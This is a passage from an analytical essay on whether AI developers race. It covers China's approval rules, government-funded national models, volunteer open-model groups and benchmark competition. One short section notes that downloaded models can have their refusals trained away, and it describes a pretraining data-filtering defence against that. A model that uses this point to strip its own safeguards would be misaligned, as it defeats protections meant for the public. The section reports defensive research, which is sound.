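Ernie Bot is good evidence that a government can keep a company with shareholders from opening its product to the public. Baidu lost less by waiting than it would have in an open market. ByteDance received approval in the same first batch, according to The Decoder's *China's AI boom continues as 40 new models clear regulatory hurdles*, and OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China. By making all the Chinese developers wait, the CAC could ease the pressure on each to release before the others.

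Critics reply that the rules exist to protect the Party's control over information. The tests' content largely supports this view, though the standard also covers privacy, discrimination and other harms that concern regulators elsewhere. A government's purpose doesn't change the length of a delay, but it affects which models the government stops. The CAC could hold up a harmless chatbot over its answers about Chinese history and approve a far more dangerous one that gave the answers it wanted.

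The evidence that the rules became lighter is mixed. The April 2023 draft would have made providers guarantee the accuracy of their training data, whereas the final version requires only "effective measures" to improve it. The 2024 document set the threshold for acting against users at three illegal inputs in a row or five in a day, and the 2025 standard lets providers choose the number. But the pass marks stayed the same, and the CAC added new rules and enforcement campaigns. Competition with the United States is a plausible reason for the 2023 concessions, though officials also wanted a new industry to help the domestic economy.

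China's approval rules have slowed training little, if at all. They do not limit a model's size or the computing power used to build it. Developers that want to serve the Chinese public must filter their training data and spend time making answers acceptable, and a delayed launch delays revenue. These burdens may have slowed some companies a little, but DeepSeek's releases since 2024 suggest that they did not keep a determined developer from advancing.

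### The state as regulator and as developer

The CAC will probably get the blame if a chatbot embarrasses the Party, but it loses little if a company launches three months late, because it does not have to win an AI race. A state laboratory or a mayor whose city has an AI park has nearly the opposite incentives. The CAC's caution is therefore no evidence that a government would be careful with its own model. It is also weak evidence of whether Chinese companies want to race, because they did not choose to wait.

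In practice the two roles overlap. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed developer, helped draft the 2024 technical document. In October 2025 the CAC and the national planning agency issued *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), which encouraged government offices to use large models for paperwork, surveillance and forecasting. Three months later Beijing's government boasted that the city had more than 200 approved models, the most of any city (*Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity*, Beijing Municipal Government, 2026). Cities that treat approvals as an achievement have reason to help their own companies win approval quickly.

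China's leaders have accepted delays to releases in a market they control, where they can make every company wait. They have not required approval for training, where a delay would set China back most in its competition with the United States. This fits the coordination-trap account, but the government may also have left training alone because it sees little political danger in a model that the public cannot use.

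## National language models paid for by governments

Most governments, unlike China's, have no domestic chatbots good enough to be worth restraining. Several of them have paid for their own language models to avoid depending on American or Chinese companies, an aim officials call sovereign AI.

| Programme | Funder | Published budget | First model | Latest model by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
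| Falcon | Abu Dhabi's government | No total; $300 million pledged to the Falcon Foundation in 2024 | May 2023 | October 2026 |
| OpenEuroLLM | The EU and project partners | €37.4 million over three years, about €20 million of it from the EU | December 2026 | December 2026 |
| Apertus | Switzerland's federal institutes of technology | 20 million francs for 2025–2028, plus supercomputer time | September 2025 | July 2026 |
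| South Korea's contest | The science ministry | About 530 billion won ($380 million) | December 2025 | November 2026 |

### Falcon and the leaderboard

The Technology Innovation Institute is the applied research arm of an Abu Dhabi government council. In May 2023 it published Falcon 40B, an open-weight model with 40 billion parameters. Falcon immediately ranked first on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where Hugging Face ranked open models by their average score on four tests. The institute initially required businesses to pay royalties if their earnings from the model passed a threshold, but it dropped the requirement within days.

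The ranking depended partly on the scoring software. In June of that year, Hugging Face looked into complaints and found that Meta's LLaMA 65B scored about 49 on one of the four tests under the leaderboard's method and about 64 under the original one. Falcon's score changed much less, so the method determined which model scored higher on that test.

Meta took the lead in July with Llama 2. On 6 September the institute released Falcon 180B, which scored 68.74 against 67.35 for the largest Llama 2 and had used more than four times as much computation.

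The institute was already training Falcon 180B when Llama 2 came out, seven weeks before Falcon 180B's own release. Training took about 7 million chip-hours on at most 4,096 chips, which is at least 71 days. So although the institute wanted first place, it did not start training the model in response to Llama 2.

In November the Chinese start-up 01.AI took the lead with a model less than a fifth of the size. The institute's later models were also much smaller. Falcon 2, from May 2024, had 11 billion parameters. Falcon H1R, from January 2026, has 7 billion, and the institute advertised it as matching larger models from Microsoft, Alibaba and Nvidia, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Computer Weekly's *UAE unveils Falcon Perception in push for AI independence* describes an image-interpreting model with only about 600 million parameters.

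The institute still seeks high rankings. Computer Weekly's *UAE’s TII challenges big tech dominance with open source Falcon AI models* reports that one Falcon model leads a leaderboard for Arabic. Al Bayan reported that the institute released a model for the Emirati dialect in October 2026 and said the model had beaten every open model tested on a benchmark for that dialect. The largest laboratories hardly enter these contests. The institute's chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, told Computer Weekly that the United Arab Emirates should be "not just a consumer of frontier technologies". National prestige explains the institute's pursuit of rankings better than profit does, since anyone can download the models, though Abu Dhabi also expects them to help its economy.

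### Two programmes with other aims

OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 universities, companies and computing centres, began work in February 2025. It describes its aims as openness, compliance with EU rules and linguistic diversity. Its coordinator, Jan Hajič, had expected the first models by mid-2026. The first official model, Prelude 9B, came out on 2 December, according to GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026).

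Prelude, a model from the OpenEuroLLM consortium, covers 36 languages, but about 80 per cent of its training text is English. It is a base model, which continues a text but has not learned to follow instructions, and the consortium calls it experimental. The consortium's *Prelude 9B* says the model's design closely follows Alibaba's Qwen 3. The consortium published the code, the training logs and most of the data so that researchers can trace how the model changed during training.

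The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL built Apertus with the national supercomputing centre. They launched it on 2 September 2025 (Allen, 2025, *Switzerland launches transparent ChatGPT alternative*). PCtipp's *Schweizer KI-Sprachmodell Apertus ist verfügbar* gives its sizes as 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The training text covers more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh and Swiss German, and 40 per cent of it is not English.

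The Swiss AI Initiative says the developers also removed personal data and left out websites whose owners had opted out. A group in a hurry would be tempted to keep that text, though leaving it out may have done the model little harm. Fan and colleagues, whose team included researchers from the same universities, found in 2025 that respecting opt-outs barely reduced a model's general knowledge, though it lost more in specialised fields such as biomedicine.

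People had downloaded Apertus more than four million times by September 2026, but weaknesses on key tasks still limited it, according to *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* (Ibrahim, 2026). It has attracted users who particularly need privacy or openness. *Apertus 1.5* (dcod.ch, 2026) reports that the canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents and that a Basel news site uses it to search debates in the cantonal parliament.

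### Restraint or lack of computers

Training a model takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations, because each parameter takes part in about six operations for every token of training text. For Prelude, that is 6 × 9.1 billion × 10 trillion, or about 5.5 × 10²³ operations. The table compares the training computation of the public models with the research group Epoch AI's estimates for two commercial ones.

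| Model | Released | Operations | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1/24 |
| Falcon 180B | 2023 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 1/130 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1 |
| Apertus 70B | 2025 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1/80 |
| Prelude 9B | 2026 | 5.5 × 10²³ | 1/900 |

Falcon 180B used about a sixth as much computation as GPT-4, the leading model of its year. Apertus used more than Falcon, but companies had increased their computation so much by 2025 that Apertus used only an eightieth as much as Grok 4.

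Neither European programme could have raced at the frontier. Alps, the Swiss supercomputer, has just over 10,000 AI chips. Running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, which is typical of large training runs, they would take nearly four years to repeat Grok 4's training, even if no one else used the machine.

Both programmes could still choose how close to their limits to go. Apertus 2.0 will be the largest model the Swiss can train on their own machines, according to its co-leader, Imanol Schlag, quoted in Blick's *Apertus 2.0*. It is due in 2027 and will concentrate on programming, mathematics and multi-step tasks, which are also priorities for commercial laboratories. Lack of hardware seems to be what holds this team back. Schlag's stated motive, however, is independence, because Switzerland cannot count on access to foreign models. Blick gives the example of Anthropic blocking Claude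 in June 2026 because of US export controls.

OpenEuroLLM used less of the computing power available to it. It trained Prelude on 1,024 of the nearly 14,000 AI chips in the Italian supercomputer Leonardo, though it had to share the machine with other researchers. It used less than a tenth of the computation that went into Apertus. Its first model came about six months late, with no public sign of alarm.

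The European Commission is more ambitious than the consortium it funds. In February 2026 it invited proposals for a separate model with more than 400 billion parameters, and in June it chose a consortium called EUROPA, led by the Italian company Domyn. *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model* (Pala, 2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, as saying the project would show that "we can match the best". Training a 400-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would take only about 7 per cent of the computation used to train Grok 4, even if the model used every parameter for each token.

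### South Korea's contest

South Korea's government deliberately set up a race in June 2025, when its science ministry launched a contest to build a national foundation model, a general model that others can adapt. The ministry chose five teams and planned to eliminate the weakest about every six months until two remained. Surviving teams receive chips, data and the official title of "K-AI" developer. The goal was at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). The Korean teams therefore have to improve whenever OpenAI or Google improves its best model.

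The ministry gave 40 points for benchmark tests, 35 for experts' opinions and 25 for users'. In January 2026 it dropped NC AI and an early favourite, Naver Cloud. The ministry said Naver had adapted existing foreign models, although the rules required it to train one from scratch, according to The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project*.

That left three teams, one fewer than planned, so the ministry opened a fourth spot to newcomers and to companies it had rejected. Naver, NC AI and Kakao all declined to apply. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026), an industry insider said that many companies saw "limited returns relative to the risks". The pursuit of profit kept companies out of a race the government wanted, much as it had in the United States in the 1980s. The start-up Motif Technologies took the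 spot.

The second cut, in August, caused the sharpest dispute. It eliminated Motif, which had scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combination of nine tests, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG AI Research. But the index counted for only 25 of the 100 points in the evaluation, as iNews24 explained, so Motif's 16-point lead over LG on the index gave it only four more points. LG came first with the experts and the public, and Motif finished last overall.

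Motif asked for detailed scores and for proof that users had not known whose model they were testing, according to Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*. The ministry replied that the teams had agreed to the criteria, and in September it rejected Motif's objection. An adjunct professor at Gachon University warned that giving benchmarks more weight would mean optimising the national budget for a foreign leaderboard, as 서 (2026) reported in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*.

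In November, LG released K-EXAONE 2.5, which improved on its weakest area, office automation. In LG's own tests, the model scored 74.6 on an office automation benchmark, up from 16.9 for the previous version. LG also cut the number of supported languages from ten to two, Korean and English, according to 이 (2026), in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중*. LG had earlier said it had to build much larger models to compete with the global leaders (안 and 서 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것*).

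The Korean models remain far behind. On 2 December the best of them scored 14 on a new and harder version of the index and LG's scored 8, compared with 66 for the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to ITHome's *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能，实测却与前沿模型最高差 58 分*. Lee (2026) reported in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* that the ministry had raised its support for the final round from about 768 Nvidia B200 chips to 1,000. If each team gets that many, and the chips again run at 40 per cent of their rated speed, five months of uninterrupted training would provide about a fortieth of Grok 4's computation.

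### The reply to Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Mythos, the model that reportedly also led DeepSeek's founder to seek investors. South Korea's deputy science minister, Ryu Je-myung, told reporters in October that the preview had made the ministry question its plan. According to ZDNet Korea, companies and experts said the nature of the competition had changed, and the ministry concluded that the existing contest was too small. The ministry now plans to put 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), nearly nine times the original contest's budget, into a separate programme for frontier models from early 2027, and to seek matching private investment.

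Few governments have named a rival's model so plainly as the reason for spending more. But Ryu was defending an awkward change of plan, and Mythos was a convenient excuse. The lawmaker Han Dong-hoon pointed out that American and Chinese AI was already advancing when the contest began, and said, "What was lacking was our strategy." The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, also wanted frontier models for defence against cyberattacks, which is a reason to have them even without a race.

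The companies in the contest have shareholders, so their hurry is weak evidence about developers without a profit motive. The ministry's conduct is better evidence, because the ministry earns no dividend from a Korean model. It still set the companies a target that rises as their foreign rivals improve, and it sought more money when those rivals pulled ahead.

### The Genesis Mission

The United States does not need to pay for a national chatbot, because American companies already build the leading ones. President Trump's executive order of 24 November 2025 launched the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to science. The order describes a race for "global technology dominance" and compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition.

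The Department of Energy is to connect its laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and automated experiments on one platform and train specialised scientific models on the data. It relies on companies for chips, cloud computing and general-purpose models. In December 2025 it announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia.

The government is content to leave frontier models to companies, and not for lack of computers. Solstice, a machine planned for Argonne National Laboratory, is to have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. By the same calculation as for Alps, it could repeat Grok 4's training in about nine weeks. The government's rivalry with other countries gives it a reason to help the companies go faster.

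The Manhattan Project also used contractors, but DuPont, which built the project's plutonium plants, accepted a fee of one dollar above its costs. The Genesis order sets no comparable limit on what its partners may earn.

### The case for public AI

Some advocates want governments to own general-purpose models outright. The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier have argued for such "public AI" since 2023. A company has to earn back what it spends, so it has reason to release products early and to serve whoever pays most. A public developer is funded by the government and answers to voters through their representatives, so it could take its time, publish its methods and serve people who would not be profitable customers.

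Apertus supports part of this argument. There is little money in a model that handles Romansh, and the Swiss universities could include the language without considering profit. They also published far more about how they trained the model than most companies do.

But the other programmes still competed, even without investors to satisfy. Abu Dhabi wanted a high rank, and Seoul wanted to keep up with developers in California. A public model also has to attract users. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public bodies to choose a frontier model over the national one if they can get it (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). A ministry that wants people to use its model then faces much the same pressure from customers that Chiang's argument predicts for a charity.

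Some advocates of public AI themselves appeal to rivalry. In "The National Security Case for Public AI" (2024), Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal argued that it is dangerous for a government to depend on a few companies for such an important technology. This argument may persuade a legislature to pay for a public laboratory, but a laboratory founded for national security would have a strong reason to race against other countries.

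### Where the signs of racing appear

South Korea clearly shows two of the four signs. After a rival's release, the government changed its plan and proposed to spend far more. The institute behind Falcon spent heavily in pursuit of first place in 2023, but later stopped trying to match the largest models. OpenEuroLLM and Apertus show neither sign so far, although the Commission's choice of EUROPA suggests that Europe's restraint depends on which officials fund the work.

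None of the four programmes is known to have skipped a safety check to overtake a rival. Falcon's maker signed international safety commitments in 2024. OpenEuroLLM published Prelude with a warning that it was not yet safety-aligned, which matters little for a small experimental model. The Korean contest's published criteria did not list safety separately, so a team could not be sure that extra safety testing would earn it any points.

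South Korea also had the clearest chance to slow down. It could have kept to the modest national model for industry and public offices that Bae said many users needed, but the ministry decided to continue the contest and pursue frontier models as well. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University urged the ministry to state the new programme's purpose first, because the frontier will have moved by next year.

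## Volunteer and academic groups that build open models

Volunteer collectives and university groups come closest to the kind of developer that could test both Lovely's claim about owners and Chiang's claim about markets. Several of them started by trying to copy a model that a company had kept closed.

### EleutherAI's copy of GPT-3

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper about GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, but it sold access to the model and kept the weights secret. That July Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao opened a chat server for people who wanted to build their own version. They soon named the group EleutherAI, after the Greek word for liberty. *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022) describes the early members as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. The founders didn't expect to get very far, but they were stuck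 at home in a pandemic with little else to do, according to EleutherAI.

In 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2, Leahy built his own version of it. Safety researchers persuaded him not to release it because doing so would set a bad precedent. A year later he joined a project whose whole purpose was to release models.

EleutherAI's volunteers had nothing to sell and no money for computing, so they relied on donations. Google lent them chips through a free programme for researchers. In January 2021 CoreWeave, which sold cloud computing, promised them free use of enough chips to train a model the size of GPT-3. In return, EleutherAI would thank CoreWeave prominently, publish the weights and try to make a smaller version that was cheaper to run. Microsoft had an exclusive licence to GPT-3, and Stella Biderman, who announced the deal to members, said CoreWeave was excited about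 "breaking Microsoft's monopoly".

| Model | Released | Parameters | Fraction of GPT-3's size | Source of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | March 2021 | 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion | Up to 1/65 | Google |
| GPT-J | June 2021 | 6 billion | 1/29 | Google |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 billion | 1/9 | CoreWeave |

Each model was the largest open model of its kind when it came out, a record that Biderman later cited in a statement to the US Senate. The group was evidently proud of this record but didn't hurry. The finished GPT-Neo models sat on members' hard drives for several months because nobody expected much interest in them. GPT-NeoX-20B took a year, partly because of a worldwide chip shortage, according to EleutherAI. The group never built the full-sized copy.

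### The case for publishing

Critics inside and outside the group worried that it was spreading a dangerous technology. EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* gives three replies.

1. Some safety research needs the model itself. To work out how a model reaches its answers, researchers have to examine its parameters, which a company selling access does not let them do. Models of GPT-3's size had not caused a catastrophe, so the time to study them was before larger ones became dangerous.
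2. The GPT-3 paper had done more than 99 per cent of the damage. It told everyone that a simple design would keep improving with more computing, and any well-funded group could act on that. EleutherAI cited an OpenAI estimate that its lead over copies was six months at best.
3. Withholding language models would not stop propaganda. Troll farms were already cheap, and society needed to study the new tools in order to build defences.

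The first reply has held up best, since researchers outside the companies later used these models to study memorised training data and the inner workings of language models. The second is partly right. Huawei and its partners announced a Chinese model with 200 billion parameters 11 months after the GPT-3 paper. EleutherAI also argued that if volunteers could build such a model, "just about anyone can". But its own volunteers needed 20 months and donated chips to build one a ninth the size of GPT-3, so secrecy about the weights delayed poorer groups far more than rich ones.

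EleutherAI said it would withhold a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because no one could know what it might do. A group that only builds models after others have built larger ones never has to act on that promise.

### BigScience and BLOOM

BigScience began in May 2021 as a year-long series of workshops, according to *Large Language Models Unbound*. The company Hugging Face launched it with support from French public bodies, according to CNRS's *Release of largest trained open-science multilingual language model ever*. More than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered, though only hundreds contributed directly. They divided the work among 30 groups, whose members included lawyers, linguists and philosophers.

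BLOOM has 176 billion parameters, one billion more than GPT-3. Its developers trained it on Jean Zay, a supercomputer owned by the French state, using 384 chips for about three and a half months. The computing grant was worth an estimated €3 million. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) estimate in *BLOOM* that this final run caused only 37 per cent of the project's carbon emissions from computing. Smaller experiments and tests caused the rest, so preparation also used a lot of computing.

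BigScience released BLOOM on 12 July 2022 under a licence with 13 restrictions on its use. For example, users may not give medical advice with it or pass off its text as written by a person. The licence is legally binding, but BigScience has no technical means of enforcing it because it cannot see what people do with a model they have downloaded.

In a comparison on English tasks, BLOOM roughly matched the original GPT-3, which was by then two years old. It trailed newer models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, as well as Meta's OPT, an open model released ten weeks earlier. On a programming test, it solved 15.5 per cent of the problems at the first attempt, against 28.8 per cent for a much smaller OpenAI model built for code. But BigScience had not set out to lead in English, and BLOOM, which covers 46 human languages, translated between many of them as well as specialised systems did.

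The BLOOM team changed its training plan once in response to a rival's research. While the model was training, DeepMind published evidence that large models needed more data than developers had been giving them. The team used what was left of its fixed grant to add 25 billion tokens to the planned 341 billion.

### Copies in days

By 2023 a university group could imitate a leading product in weeks if a company had already paid to train the underlying model. Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, to approved researchers in February 2023, and the weights soon leaked. In *Alpaca*, published on 13 March, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) announced a chatbot-style model that had cost less than $600 to make. The Stanford team had an OpenAI model write 52,000 examples of instructions and good answers, then trained the smallest LLaMA on them.

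The price is misleading because Alpaca relied on models that Meta and OpenAI had already built. Training it took eight chips about three hours, or 24 chip-hours, but Meta had used about 82,000 chip-hours to train the underlying model. The training examples came from OpenAI's own product. In a small blind comparison, the team preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and OpenAI's 89 times. But in "The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues found that such models copied ChatGPT's confident style much better than its knowledge. Human raters liked the answers, but tests of factual accuracy showed that most of the gap with ChatGPT remained.

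Stanford's demonstration had a content filter and a watermark for identifying Alpaca's text, according to Gizmodo. The team took the demonstration offline on 21 March, eight days after the announcement, because of the hosting cost and what it called "the inadequacies of our content filters". This did little to contain the model, since the data and training code stayed online, as AI Business' *That Was Fast* noted.

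Willison (2023) reported in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* that hobbyists got LLaMA running on a $35-class computer and then a phone within three days. On 24 March the software company Databricks announced Dolly, which it made by training EleutherAI's GPT-J on Alpaca's examples for under $30. Six days later a group led by Berkeley researchers released Vicuna, trained on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared.

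DeepSeek's R1 set off a similar rush in January 2025. Four days after its release, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley published TinyZero, which applied R1's training method to a model with 3 billion parameters. Rewarded for correct solutions to a number puzzle, the model learned to check and revise its own attempts. It was a toy problem, and the model came nowhere near R1's general ability. Within days of R1's release, Hugging Face also started Open-R1, a longer project to rebuild the training data and code that DeepSeek had kept private.

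| Copy | What it followed | Days later | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | GPT-3 paper | 297 | Donated chips |
| BLOOM | GPT-3 paper | 775 | Grant worth about €3 million |
| Alpaca | OpenAI's text-davinci-003 | 105 | Under $600 |
| Vicuna | ChatGPT | 120 | About $300 |
| TinyZero | R1 | 4 | Under $30 |

The delays are not strictly comparable, because BLOOM's developers trained a full-sized model from scratch, while the three latest teams adapted models built by others. The delays also don't prove that anyone rushed. A group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology published a similar result the day after TinyZero, but said it had finished many of its experiments before R1 came out.

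### EleutherAI and Ai2 after the first copies

EleutherAI stopped trying to build the largest open model. Leahy and Black left to found Conjecture, a safety company that decided not to publish its models by default. In early 2023, the remaining leaders turned the collective into a nonprofit institute funded by donations and grants, because members could not keep up serious research on top of full-time jobs. EleutherAI said it had trained large models only because researchers needed them and nobody else would release any. Now that others did, it said, it could study models instead of training them. EleutherAI says the institute has 15 full- and part-time staff, fewer than the 20 or more full-time researchers it reported at the start.

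EleutherAI now works partly on the danger its critics raised. Anyone who downloads a model can train away its refusals, so safeguards added at the end of training give little protection. In "Deep Ignorance" (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues from EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute removed text about biological threats before training began. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training and did not noticeably harm the models' other abilities. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on the removed material. The method offers no protection if a user supplies the dangerous information or connects the model to a search engine, because the filtered models could still use information they were given.

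The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, has taken over much of EleutherAI's earlier role. It publishes the training data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo models as well as the weights. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million, about half each, to its open models for science. Olmo 3, released that November, has up to 32 billion parameters. Its training used roughly a five-hundredth of the computation used to train Grok 4, by the same calculation as for the national models.

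Ai2 is also closer to racing than EleutherAI was. In August 2025 Nathan Lambert, one of its senior researchers, launched a campaign for American open models, arguing that Chinese laboratories had taken the lead and that the United States needed at least 10,000 advanced chips to build such models. He was asking for more spending to match a rival, but the rival was a country and the campaign was his personal project.

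### Do followers make leaders go faster?

A group that follows cannot set the pace, but it could make the race more dangerous by helping others catch up. In the Armstrong model's two-team example, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the risk of disaster was 75 per cent. If the trailing team gains 0.05 of capability from published data and code, the lead shrinks to 0.15 and the risk rises to 81 per cent, even though the group that published them was not trying to win. This mechanism is plausible, since Meta used part of EleutherAI's training data for LLaMA.

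There is little evidence that any leader reacted this way. The best is a memo by a Google engineer, Luke Sernau, titled "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI", which leaked in May 2023. He listed Alpaca, Vicuna and other cheap models week by week and warned that open developers were overtaking Google. But he wanted Google to work with them rather than outrun them, and Hassabis, who runs Google's AI research, said publicly that he disagreed with the memo.

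OpenAI cut the price of GPT-3 by two-thirds in September 2022, seven weeks after BLOOM's release. It attributed the cut to more efficient software. No published message connects the cut with BLOOM, or shows a leading laboratory moving a release earlier because of a volunteer or university group. Altman promised to make some releases earlier after R1, but R1 came from a company with thousands of chips.

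Followers may instead make leaders more secretive, because a laboratory that expects cheap copies has a reason to publish less. Outside safety researchers then have less to examine. In March 2023 OpenAI withheld the size, data and training method of GPT-4, citing "the competitive landscape" as well as safety. Its main concern was probably other companies, and Alpaca had been announced only the day before, too late to affect the decision.

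### Sharing results

Phang and colleagues argue that open groups waste less effort because each can build on the others' data and code. For example, BigScience tested BLOOM with EleutherAI's software, and Biderman was a major contributor to both projects, even though the two groups could have competed to build the first open model of GPT-3's size. Gan's model supports the stronger claim that developers who publish everything immediately have no lead to compete for.

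The leading companies can read EleutherAI's work but do not publish all of their own, so they gain more from sharing than EleutherAI does. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that a better-funded laboratory can take an idea from the public chat and finish it first, and they accept that risk in order to work openly. Sharing also doesn't prevent all duplication. Meta and BigScience, for example, trained open models of nearly the same size in the same year. If sharing does save effort, the field as a whole moves faster, which has a downside for anyone who thinks it is already moving too fast.

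### A race for credit

These groups chose what to work on in response to rivals' releases, but those releases seldom determined when they finished. The volunteers waited for chips, and BigScience followed its grant's timetable. The copies made in 2023 and 2025 came much faster, probably partly for the sake of reputation, since the first group to reproduce a famous result gets most of the attention. Curiosity and a price of $30 would also explain the speed.

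Stanford is the only one of these groups known to have released a public demonstration with safeguards it soon judged inadequate. There is no evidence that a competitor hurried the release, and the team lost little by taking it down. None of the groups tried to match a company's budget, apart from Lambert's appeal, and none could have.

Because these groups have so little money, most of their restraint is not evidence about whether they would race. The exception is EleutherAI's decision to stop building ever larger models. EleutherAI was well known and had three records it might have wanted to keep, and it could have looked for a rich sponsor, as OpenAI's founders did when they fell behind Google. It stopped once other developers were releasing the kind of models it wanted researchers to have. In the formal model's terms, its enmity was close to zero, meaning it hardly minded if another developer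 won. Its choice counts against the strongest form of the coordination-trap account.

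## Academic competition for the best benchmark score

Academic researchers compete for credit all the time, not only when they hurry to copy a famous model. They usually earn it by publishing a discovery first, but in much of machine learning they can also earn it by getting the best score yet on a benchmark, a standard test for comparing systems. Their universities have no shareholders, and winning seldom brings them money directly. The best evidence of how such competition affects research quality comes from biology.

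### Credit for being first

In "Priorities in Scientific Discovery" (1957), the sociologist Robert Merton argued that scientists have to show that nobody preceded them because science rewards originality with recognition. He concluded that those in quarrels such as the one between Newton and Leibniz over calculus were defending a rule of their profession rather than acting out of vanity. His evidence was that modest people had fought similar battles and bystanders with nothing to gain had joined in.

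Partha Dasgupta and Paul David gave an economic reason for the priority rule in "Toward a New Economics of Science" (1994). A second discovery of the same fact adds little to what society knows, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the second scientist worked independently or copied the first. Nor can they observe effort well enough to pay for it. Rewarding the first discoverer avoids these problems and encourages publication, since scientists get no credit for findings they keep secret. Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) describe science as a non-market system in which priority gives people a reason to disclose what they know.

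In practice, scientists who come second still get some credit. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein compared winners and losers of races to work out the same protein structure. Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* reports that the second team's project was nearly 20 per cent less likely to appear in a top journal, and its papers received 21 per cent fewer citations. In the formal model's terms, a rival's success harms a scientist enough to create some enmity, even if neither expects a profit.

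### State-of-the-art claims

Benchmarks give machine-learning researchers a simple way to claim priority. A team that beats the previous best score by half a point can claim the state of the art, and the next team has to beat the new score. Developers with other aims, such as Falcon's maker, have made such claims too.

A record benchmark score can help a paper get accepted, because reviewers can understand it quickly, and get cited, because researchers who later compare their results with it have to cite the paper. Accepted and cited papers help their authors get jobs. Conference organisers evidently worry that reviewers give records too much weight. The reviewer guide for ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, says that the lack of a state-of-the-art result is not in itself a reason to reject a paper.

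The number of competitors has grown quickly. NeurIPS, another leading conference, received 21,575 valid submissions to its main track in 2025, more than twice the 9,467 it received in 2020. AAAI reviewed 23,680 for its January 2026 meeting and accepted 17.6 per cent. But having more competitors doesn't prove that researchers are racing. The acceptance rate at NeurIPS rose from 20 per cent in 2020 to about 25 per cent in 2025. Conferences also set one deadline for everybody, which makes it hard to tell whether a team hurried to beat a rival or just to submit on time.

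For "The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research" (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues read 100 highly cited papers from the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML and recorded the qualities that each paper presented as good. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) reports that, in an earlier version of the study, performance was one of these qualities in 87 per cent of the papers, and notes that pursuing performance often means training larger models. In the published version, only 15 per cent of the papers connected their project to a need in society, and 1 per cent discussed possible harm.

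Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), argues that even technical values such as accuracy are not politically neutral. Researchers who pursue accuracy above all are still choosing what matters. The study covered only highly cited papers, so it cannot show that emphasizing performance leads to more citations. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) leaves the relationship between stated values and citations or funding for future work.

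### Faults in benchmark papers

Competition for records gives researchers a reason to make their own method look better than it is, and several studies have found faults that have this effect.

Papers usually compare a new method with an older one, called the baseline. If researchers spend months tuning their new method and an afternoon on the baseline, the baseline will be weak and the new method will probably win. In "Are We Really Making Much Progress?" (2019), Maurizio Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tried to reproduce 18 neural-network methods for recommending things such as films and products. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort, and simple older methods often beat six of those.

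A team that publishes only its best run could claim a record without having improved anything, because many methods start from random settings and their scores vary from run to run. If the standard deviation, a measure of this spread, is 0.5 points, the best of ten runs will on average be about 0.8 points above the method's true average. In "Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters" (2018), Peter Henderson and colleagues ran one algorithm ten times, changing only the random starting point. When they averaged the runs in two groups of five, the results looked as if they came from different algorithms.

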